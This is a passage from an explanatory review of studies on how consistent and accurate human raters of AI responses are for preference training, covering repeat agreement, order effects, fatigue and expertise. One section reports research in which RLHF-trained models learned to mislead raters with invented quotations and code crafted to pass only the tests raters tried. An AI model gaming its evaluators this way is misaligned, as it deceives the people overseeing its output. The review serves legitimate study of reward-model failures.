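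Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two rates to work out why an item gets inconsistent labels. An item would be a matter of opinion if raters disagreed with each other but were each consistent, and ambiguous or difficult if they were also inconsistent with themselves. To check this, two postdoctoral researchers read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their labels did not explain the raters' agreement rates. Even trained readers apparently can't tell from reading an item why raters label it inconsistently.

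### Why judgments of similarity look more stable

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight fluent English speakers from a university community rated how similar two AI responses were, from 1 to 5. They rated overall similarity first and, a day later, similarity of meaning and of form separately. In each round, every rater saw three of the pairs again at least 12 items later, with the two responses swapped. The researchers report "high within-annotator stability".

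That description depends on how closely two scores must match. The raters repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases (67%) for overall similarity, 18 (75%) for form and 19 (79%) for meaning. All the repeat scores were within one point of the originals. One point is a generous allowance on this scale, since two different raters came that close 78 to 84% of the time. Still, the raters matched their own earlier scores better than other people's.

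The 67% for overall similarity is also a better result than the 68% for preferences, because raters are less likely to match their earlier answer by chance with five options than with two. But consistency was easier for these raters, since they saw the pairs again within a single session and judging how alike two responses are depends less on taste than judging which is better.

Some of the contrast comes from the type of judgment. A rater who changes a similarity score from 3 to 4 has barely changed her assessment, but an equally small change in preference can make her choose the other response. On Anthropic's eight-point scale, the two middle buttons recorded opposite choices, so a one-point shift between them reversed the label. Small fluctuations in judgment therefore produce many reversals when the responses are close in quality and few when they are far apart.

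### Four kinds of inconsistent answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should find out why an answer is inconsistent before deciding what to do with it. They distinguish four types:

| Type | What has happened | How it might show | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Scores vary widely on content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
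| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change when the wording changes but the meaning does not | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or uses the scale wrongly | High scores for obvious failures | Repair the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may still be unsettled | Scores stay fairly steady across repeats and rewordings | Use it for training |

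The researchers argue that the four types need different treatment and that a single noise term would treat them all alike. They are replying to the objection that a statistical model with separate error rates for each rater and item could account for all four, and they accept that such models are available.

To see how common inconsistency is, they looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored responses from their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program that measures closeness of meaning to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. They report inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms (35.7%).

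Neither percentage measures how often people change their answer to the same question. In PRISM, the program compared only the prompts, not the responses. A participant could score up to four different responses to one message, and those scores should differ if some responses are better than others. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. A robustness check in the paper's appendix finds a very different rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

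The 35.7% inconsistency rate in PluriHarms has a similar problem. It comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. One of these pairs asked for two stories about children tormenting a cat, one much more graphic than the other. Anyone who scored the graphic version 20 points higher was making the distinction the researchers expected, but PluriHarms counts those scores as inconsistent. By the rules in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases are of this kind. If they are counted as consistent, the rate falls to about 20%.

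The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged that each made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. But the average scores for those two prompts also differed by 15 points, so raters as a group considered one worse than the other. They may have reacted to the wording or seen a difference in meaning that the researchers did not. The averages were almost equal in the other two pairs, where individual differences in opposite directions canceled out.

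### The 44 identical exchanges

The closest these data come to a true repeat is 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same message. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

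Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting and a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching that the same participant scored 89 and 15. They classified 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one of these, the model declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the participant scored the response 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases (9%) were measurement artifacts. In one, a participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's message. The last case was a genuine but unsettled view about whether a model should agree with a political statement.

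The researchers chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the percentages can't show how often people rate AI responses without having a preference. To measure that, they would also have to count the identical exchanges that people scored alike. Matching exchanges by message, response and model also ignores the other replies and the earlier conversation that the participant saw. A plain greeting might deserve 100 beside three worse replies and 50 beside three better ones, and the meaning of "thank you" depends on the conversation before it. It's hard to explain scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting this way, but smaller differences could be reasonable.

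The causes are less certain than the scores, because nobody asked the participants why they had scored as they did. Instead, the researchers read each exchange and judged, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of a plausible preference about a greeting. The pattern is therefore partly a product of the method. Abercrombie and colleagues' expert readers also agreed poorly with each other, which is another reason for caution.

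A rater's scores can also change without changing which response she prefers. Suppose that she scores two responses 80 and 60 one day, and 60 and 40 a week later because she is in a worse mood. Both scores have changed by more than the 15-point threshold, but she still prefers the first response. If she had scored them 71 and 70, a two-point change in one score, well below the threshold, could have reversed her preference. For reward models trained on preference labels, repeated choices are therefore more informative than repeated scores.

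### Does inconsistency change the majority label?

Averaging over a large panel may not correct for inconsistent raters, because their errors may lean in one direction. On PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65.

The researchers then simulated small panels by drawing five raters at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they instead give the number of prompts whose label changed, which was 17 when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. They do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

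The researchers measured inconsistency without having anyone rate a prompt twice. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of each person's scores within a theme. They then divided this by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores varied about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

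A careful rater can also have a high ratio, because prompts on the same theme may differ greatly in severity. Suppose one rater scores five prompts about animal abuse 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in exact order of severity. A second, stricter rater would score each prompt 30 points higher, but the scale ends at 100, so her last score is 100 instead of 120. This cap lowers her variance from 800, the same as the first rater's, to 544, which makes her look more consistent.

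Dividing by each person's overall variance corrects for some of this, but the ceiling affects the most harmful themes most, so some distortion probably remains and could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Even if the link is real, the reversed labels do not show which raters were right, because a panel of stricter raters will score borderline prompts above 50 whether or not its members judge them better. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

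### Can developers identify inconsistent raters in advance?

Ghafouri and colleagues found no useful predictor of inconsistency in what was known about the PluriHarms raters, including their age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion, use of social media and psychological traits. In their model, differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the variance in the inconsistency ratio, compared with about half for the theme of the prompts, so no personal trait could have explained much. The narrow range of repeat agreement among Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers is consistent with this.

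The list included education but not knowledge of the subject. A person may be reliable about privacy but not about reactor safety, and an average across themes would hide that. In the political surveys, knowledge of a particular issue predicted stability better than general knowledge did. Similarly, the failure of broad traits to predict reliability here is little evidence either way on whether subject knowledge matters.

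### Were the raters just not paying attention?

Inattention is the simplest explanation when a rater gives the same greeting scores of 10 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently, but they give no figures. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and type of content, so it can't all be random error or disengagement.

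The second point doesn't rule out inattention, because people pay more attention to some things than to others. Eighteen of the 44 cases from PRISM were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, where participants have the least reason to think about the score. The researchers suggest that people who gave high scores to responses that only repeated the message had not read them. Abercrombie and colleagues also accept that inattention may explain some of their results.

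Even attentive raters are not fully consistent, although attention seems to prevent the largest changes in score. The similarity study by Qiu and colleagues included some pairs in which both responses were identical. The raters gave these pairs the highest score in 46 of 48 judgments and one point less in the other two, so they were evidently reading. When they saw real pairs again, they still changed between a fifth and a third of their scores, but only by one point.

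### What it would take to measure this properly

None of these studies establishes how often the crowdworkers behind a large preference dataset would repeat their choices. The direct test used only ten people, who judged responses to their own questions, and the larger studies used other kinds of label. Measuring this would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5 to 8% of their items again, preferably in a later session and after at least 20 other items. In their example, a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would need 500 extra labels, adding $250 to a $5,000 budget.

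Five hundred repeats spread over many raters would measure the overall consistency rate to within about 4 percentage points, but they would not show which raters to trust. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. With 20 items and a true rate of 74%, the margin of error for one rater is about 19 points either way, which is larger than the 14-point gap between the most and least consistent crowdworkers that Abercrombie and colleagues tested.

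## What changes a rater's choice when the responses stay the same?

A rater who reverses her choice may be answering at random, or she may be affected by a change in the order of the responses, the screen or how tired she is. Asking her may not reveal the cause. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

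### Defending a choice one did not make

Wu tested whether raters of AI text keep track of their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific each read 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and picked the better response in each. After ten of the choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, told them they had picked it, and asked them to explain why in writing. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected.

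Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9%). Eleven people made all 18 reports, and the other 39 pointed out none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu used language models to compare each justification with both responses and checked the results by hand. Only 42 justifications (21%) drew on the swapped response. Another 69 (34.5%) drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to trace to either. The participants in those 69 cases evidently remembered something about their original choice and may not have read the new page closely.

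Participants probably noticed some of the 91% of swaps they didn't report. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly mentioned it, and nine people who had reported nothing described the manipulation in a final questionnaire.

The experiment shows that many raters monitor their choices poorly, but not that they would choose differently if asked again. Wu did not show any pair a second time and leaves that test to future work. A rater who forgets which response she clicked might still pick it again for the same reasons after rereading both, and one who remembers her choice might reverse it the next day because it was a guess.

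The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels either, because participants made their choices before the justification page appeared, and an ordinary project would have recorded the response they picked. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed labels before training reward models, but that doesn't measure how often people reverse their own.

The results suggest that a written justification is a weak check on a label. A rater who clicks the wrong response by accident may then defend it, although this is less likely on professional platforms, which often keep both responses on the screen. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, false feedback about a choice influenced people's later choices. Wu did not test whether this happens with AI text.

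### Which response comes first

Researchers can test more directly whether something influences raters by changing it and keeping the responses the same. The order of the responses is the easiest thing to change, but many datasets offer only indirect evidence of its effect. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA had three to five raters from Scale AI compare each pair. Their combined judgments favored the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Most of the gap came from pairs where raters found one response only slightly better.

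The dataset has roughly 9,000 such pairs, so the gap is too large to be luck. But Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters also scored each response for helpfulness, and the second response scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. These scores can't show whether order or quality explains the gap, because raters saw both responses when scoring them, and order may have affected the scores too.

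Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, could better check whether the order of responses affects the choice. Their raters compared 720 pairs from HH-RLHF and preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. At another time, the same raters scored each response on its own, and 23% of the first responses received the top score, compared with 16% of the second. Order could not have affected those scores, so the first responses were probably better.

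*PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and AI judgments in several languages, tested the effect of order by repeating 10% of the pairs with the two responses reversed. The human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Order probably changed fewer than one in ten verdicts, since ordinary inconsistency could also change a verdict. The agreement was much higher than the 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, perhaps because the responses in *PARIKSHA* differed more in quality.

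A real order effect would do little harm if developers randomised the order. Suppose that raters favor whichever response comes second, as if its reward were higher by $b$. If response A is better than B by $\Delta$, the chance of choosing A is

$$\sigma(\Delta + b)\ \text{when A is second}, \qquad \sigma(\Delta - b)\ \text{when A is first}.$$

If order explained the whole gap in NVIDIA's data, $b$ would be about 0.13. With $\Delta = 1$, raters would choose A 75.6% of the time when it came second and 70.5% when it came first. The average is 73.0%, almost the same as the 73.1% expected without an order effect. But if one model's responses always came second, their rewards would all be 0.13 too high, and collecting more labels in the same order would not correct the error.

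### Scoring one response or comparing two

A project usually has all its raters use the same rating format, so any effect of the format won't average out. To measure this effect, Dsouza and Kovatchev trained 33 computer science students for an hour, deliberately leaving "quality" undefined. The students scored single responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs, with two students judging each item. The researchers then turned the scores into preferences by checking which response in each pair had scored higher.

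| Judgments compared | Same preference or both tied | No opposite preferences | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student's scores and comparisons | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |
| Two students' comparisons | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| Two students' scores | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |

A student's scores and comparisons favored opposite responses in 12% of pairs. In another 28%, the student showed a preference in only one of the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and comparison may measure different things.

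However, none of the students repeated a task in the same format. If they had compared the same pairs twice and agreed with themselves only 60% of the time, the change of format would explain none of the inconsistency. The students agreed with themselves across formats slightly more than they agreed with another student using the same format.

An earlier study found a larger discrepancy, mostly because of ties. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The two formats gave different results for 59% of pairs. In 45% of all pairs, only one format produced a tie. In the other 14%, the formats favored opposite responses, which is close to the students' 12%. The study pooled labels from several raters, so the 59% doesn't show how often any one person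 was inconsistent.

People may keep their answers consistent when they score and compare responses in one sitting. NVIDIA's raters scored two responses and then compared them, and the difference in scores correlated with the preference at 0.90. For the students, who did the tasks at different times, the correlation was 0.55. Part of this gap arises because NVIDIA averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, which removes much of the noise.

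Comparisons can also show differences that a five-point scale misses. NVIDIA's raters still favored one response in 45.5% of pairs where both had the same helpfulness score.

The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons or scores are more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev found about the same agreement between raters in both formats. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five people judged the visual appeal of images. Comparisons produced a kappa of 0.373, against 0.306 for preferences inferred from scores on the same 612 pairs. This modest advantage for comparisons may not carry over to text.

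*JudgmentBench* (2026) deliberately varied the quality of outputs to test which format is more accurate. Agreement between raters can't show this. Raters who compared two outputs identified the better one only 66.9% of the time, but they were more reliable and faster than raters who scored outputs against a list of criteria written by experts. The median time was 1.92 minutes for comparing and 4.73 minutes for scoring.

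The format can also affect which model appears to be better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's comparisons and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared these picks with a reference model's responses, the picks from the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, and those from the one trained on scores won 39.2%. When people scored the responses instead, the two were nearly tied. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

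### What the task draws attention to

The questions raters answer first can affect how they judge a response overall. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of raters checked responses for a list of errors before scoring their overall quality, while another group gave only the overall score. The first group's overall scores correlated more closely with the errors on the list.

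This fits Slovic's account of constructed preferences. The list may improve raters' choices if it helps them notice errors that matter, but it will push everyone who uses it in the same direction. Researchers have also used this kind of influence deliberately, by changing the interface or training people, as in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

Less obvious features of the interface may also affect a rater's choice. Lambert says their effects are poorly studied and gives the example of users who think a reasoning model is less intelligent because it answers too quickly. Two experiments that compared interfaces for judging text found opposite results.

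In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained raters judged sets of five summaries, using an old interface for 500 documents and a new one for another 500. The new interface let them highlight a word everywhere it appeared. Average agreement between raters (kappa) fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one.

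The highlighting may not have caused the drop. The task also changed, from choosing the best summary to ranking as many of the top summaries as the rater wished. The raters had six months' experience with the old interface and none with the new one, and their kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. All six told Gooding and colleagues that highlighting was useful, but one never used it, which is another reason not to rely on raters' own accounts.

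*DxHF* (2025) tested an interface that breaks each response into short claims, shows the most relevant ones in darker text and links similar claims across the two responses. On Prolific, 160 people judged five pairs from HH-RLHF with this interface and five with an ordinary one. With the new interface, their choices matched the original labels 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the ordinary one, and they took 18 seconds longer on average.

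The gain was about 38 extra matches in 800 choices, and the study used only ten pairs, none of which required professional knowledge. The original labels also came from crowdworkers and may be wrong. Software selects the claims that stand out, so participants may have matched the labels more often because it directed them all to the same points. The researchers acknowledge that the software could introduce its own bias.

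### Haste and fatigue

There appear to be no direct experiments on how time pressure or fatigue affects raters of AI text. The available studies mostly record how long raters took, which is hard to interpret because difficult pairs take longer and also cause more disagreement.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked raters' mouse movements as they read a prompt and two responses. Raters went back to a response in about half of all trials, usually the one they finally chose. They agreed with each other more when they had reread a response, but less when they had spent a long time reading. Raters may simply have spent longer on the hard pairs, so this result doesn't show that hurrying them would make them agree more.

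*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in seven raters, who each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. It plotted the time they spent on each pair in order. The raters' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To read both stories in full in 108 seconds, a person would need to read 500 words a minute, about twice an ordinary reading speed, and would have no time left to score them.

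The researchers kept an unusually fast rater's data because the rater was a professional reader, worked at a steady pace and did not distort the overall results. But a steady pace is weak evidence against fatigue, because a tired rater can spend the same time on each pair while reading less carefully. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to give the same pairs to some raters early in a session and to others late, then compare their choices.

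*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that assigns work according to raters' mood and fatigue. But the raters were simulated and became fatigued at a rate the researchers chose, so the results are not evidence about people.

### Could stress push raters in the same direction?

Tiredness might only make raters choose more randomly, or it might also make them prefer shorter responses. Averaging more labels from equally tired raters would not correct that preference.

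Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this distinction to argue that stress and distress could bias a reward model. Suppose that raters normally choose a response with probability $p_0$, that a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters under strain, and that strain changes the probability by $\delta$. The average probability is then

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta.$$

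If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability from 50% to 65%, the average becomes 53%. The reward model would score the response about 0.12 higher than the other when the two should score equally. This shift occurs even if raters are stressed at different times, as long as strain has the same average effect whenever it occurs. If strain instead raised the probability as often as it lowered it, $\delta$ would average to zero.

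Shared working conditions could also make raters' errors similar, so each additional rater would add less information. If each group has $n$ raters whose answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by $1 + (n-1)\rho$. In the researchers' example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't shift it in either direction. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

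Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also predict that raters under prolonged strain will be biased toward responses that immediately acknowledge and validate a person's feelings and are slow to move on to advice. They base this on psychological research suggesting that people use their own mood when judging other things and seek closeness when distressed.

The evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, many of whom have worked under severe strain. Direct evidence about preference raters is limited, and it includes no data showing that strain changes preference labels. Strain could also make raters favor sympathetic responses less rather than more, since an exhausted rater might find long expressions of sympathy tiresome.

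Their proposed audit examines language models rather than raters. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers per prompt from each model. Software then measures features such as how early and how often an answer validates the user's feelings. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be strongest on distressing prompts and near normal on neutral ones.

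A developer could produce the same pattern by deliberately training a model to be warm towards distressed users, so the audit can't identify the cause. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their pilot, which they have not yet run, as a test of the measurements only. The pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly released model. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about human raters under stress.

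The only one of the five predictions directly about raters is that they prefer validating responses more as they see more distressing content. Vendors could check this if they kept records of who made each choice, when they made it and which prompts they had recently read. They would need to compare choices on similar prompts, because raters may reasonably prefer warmer responses when more of the prompts are about grief or abuse.

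A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral work and then give everyone the same pairs to judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, and note that this would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

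## How does a rater's knowledge change the label?

Even a rested rater with a good interface can judge only what she understands, and three kinds of knowledge affect her choices. If she knows the subject, she can see that a response gives the wrong dose of a drug. If she knows the rating criteria, she understands what the developers mean by a word such as "helpful" and how to recognise it in a text. If she knows what she wants, she can tell which response she would rather have received.

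Few people know the subject, what the developers want, and what the user wants. A cardiologist comparing two answers to a frightened patient may know which is medically correct, but not whether the developers want short answers or what the patient would find reassuring. The patient knows what reassures him but may miss a dangerous mistake.

Subject knowledge also affects which details people pay attention to. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, read about a real civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, and the others included 68.1%, although their descriptions were almost as long. The participants didn't rate responses, but a rater who overlooks the decisive fact in a case is unlikely to notice when a response omits it.

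### A rater can be consistent and wrong

Both informed and uninformed raters can be consistent or inconsistent. The table gives an example of each combination for raters who compare responses about drug doses.

| | Makes the same choice again | Often changes her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | A pharmacist rejects the wrong dose both times | A pharmacist sees that both doses are right and wavers over which response is clearer |
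| Uninformed | A layperson picks the more detailed response both times | A layperson guesses |

Suppose one response in each of 100 pairs gives a wrong dose, and a rater always chooses the more detailed response. If the more detailed response is correct in 35 pairs, she will be right 35% of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. She will still make the same choices if she labels the pairs again, so her repeat agreement will be 100%.

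A rater who guesses is easier to detect than one who always picks the more detailed answer. If she knows the right dose in 40 of 100 pairs and flips a coin for the other 60, she will choose correctly 70% of the time and repeat 70% of her choices when she sees the pairs again. Her repeat agreement equals her accuracy, while the rater who always picks the more detailed answer repeats every choice, however often she is wrong.

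More generally, suppose that a rater's second choice is independent of her first and that her repeat agreement is $R$. Her accuracy $a$ must then lie within

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{2R-1}}{2} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}.$$

Abercrombie and colleagues found repeat agreement of about 74%. A rater with that level of agreement could be right anywhere from 15% to 85% of the time. If her agreement were 50%, she would have to be right half the time, and if it were 100%, she could be always right or always wrong. Poor repeat agreement therefore rules out high accuracy, but a rater who repeats her labels consistently can still be wrong most of the time.

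Agreement between raters has the same weakness. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock had mathematics undergraduates compare pairs of their classmates' calculus scripts. In 29 comparisons, a student happened to be shown their own script beside someone else's, and every time the student preferred their own. These students would probably have chosen their own script again, whichever script was better.

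### Do raters notice factual errors?

Two studies from 2023 tested whether crowdworkers penalise factual errors. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and adding factual or language errors. MTurk crowdworkers compared all the answers in pairs, and 20 "experts" compared a sample of 200 pairs.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model. If one answer is 100 points above another, raters should prefer it 64% of the time.

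| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

By these ratings, crowdworkers would choose a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time, and experts would do so 31% of the time. Length also influenced the experts, who would choose a long answer with one minor error over a short correct one about 65% of the time.

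Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, crowdworkers rated short answers with major errors almost the same as short correct answers, at 955 and 963. Experts rated them 787 and 1040. Crowdworkers therefore didn't judge accuracy reliably even when asked about it directly.

However, this is weak evidence about subject knowledge. Wu and Aji left out questions that needed specialised expertise, and their experts were people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Some of the errors were also absurd, such as an answer about coping with stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. Anyone who read that answer carefully could have rejected it, so the crowdworkers may have lacked care or time more than knowledge. The experts took about two minutes per comparison, while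 crowdworkers could submit a choice after 20 seconds.

Inattention is a less convincing explanation for the results in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, because most of its crowdworkers were evidently reading the responses. When one of the responses they saw belonged to a different request, they rated it below the other more than 97% of the time.

One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in each response, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusals to answer, while another group scored overall quality. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Either the second group missed many of the factual errors, or they noticed them but cared more about other things. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than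 about refusals (0.94), which suggests factual errors were harder to spot.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

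The researchers' labels only approximate the truth, and they acknowledge that these labels are not strictly unbiased. But if the result is right, the crowdworkers erred systematically, trusting confident text too much and hesitant text too little. A reward model trained on such judgments could learn to favor confidence itself. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, though this might be partly because better responses tend to be more assertive.

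### Responses that are harder to judge

How much a rater needs to know depends on the responses, which training can change. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find a model's mistakes harder to spot after RLHF. It used two small models, one that answered questions about a long passage and one that wrote programs.

The 35 raters for the passage task were experienced readers from Upwork, and the ten for the programming task were students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer, and the students had ten minutes to judge a program. The readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, which gave them an incentive to judge carefully.

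| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Reward model trained on choices by users of a public chatbot-comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

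The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the passage task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more coherent arguments. On the programming task, it wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests raters tried. In one example, a wrong program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for a wrong program from the original model. The raters' own tests revealed errors only in the original model's program.

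The raters were at least as diligent with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the passage task before and after the models' training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem.

The rewards used to train the models came from other people's judgments or, for programming, from a rule designed to imitate how raters check code, rather than from these raters. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different abilities, so we can't tell how much it would have helped raters to know more. On the passage task, lack of time was probably a greater obstacle than lack of knowledge. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which is too long to read properly in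 three minutes.

The models are small and old by current standards, but the experiment shows how the same knowledge can become inadequate as a model trains. A rater may know enough to catch the mistakes the model makes at the start of training but not the ones it makes at the end.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

MultiPref, a public preference dataset, allows a more direct test of how expertise affects labels because two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair of responses. It contains 10,461 pairs from six models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field.

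Jha (2026) used these labels in *Whose Gold?* to measure how often experts and crowdworkers differ. The two experts who judged each pair gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, which left those pairs without a single expert label. Jha therefore focused on 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group preferred a response while the other called a tie.

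Jha is an independent researcher, and *Whose Gold?* is a preprint. Its code will be public only after a journal or conference accepts the paper. Nobody appears to have replicated the result yet.

Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum because pairs on which raters agree tend to be easier. But the rate for the whole dataset depends on how one settles disagreements within a group. The groups pick opposite winners on only 2.5% of pairs if those disagreements count as ties, but on 29.8% if they are settled in favor of response A.

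A more serious problem is that two pairs of raters can disagree even if all four have the same knowledge. Suppose that every rater has a probability $p$ of choosing response A, and ignore ties. Among the items where both pairs are unanimous, the share on which they name opposite winners is

$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)^2},$$

which is 11% when $p$ is 0.8. Real items differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration. Still, ordinary inconsistency could produce a figure as large as 9.2% with no difference in expertise. It would be more informative to know whether an expert disagrees with a crowdworker more often than with another expert. Jha reports only how often experts disagree with each other.

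Jha's second comparison strengthens this doubt. It uses MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts both compared responses to these questions. On 246 items where the members of each group all agreed with one another, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers, yet the two groups differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

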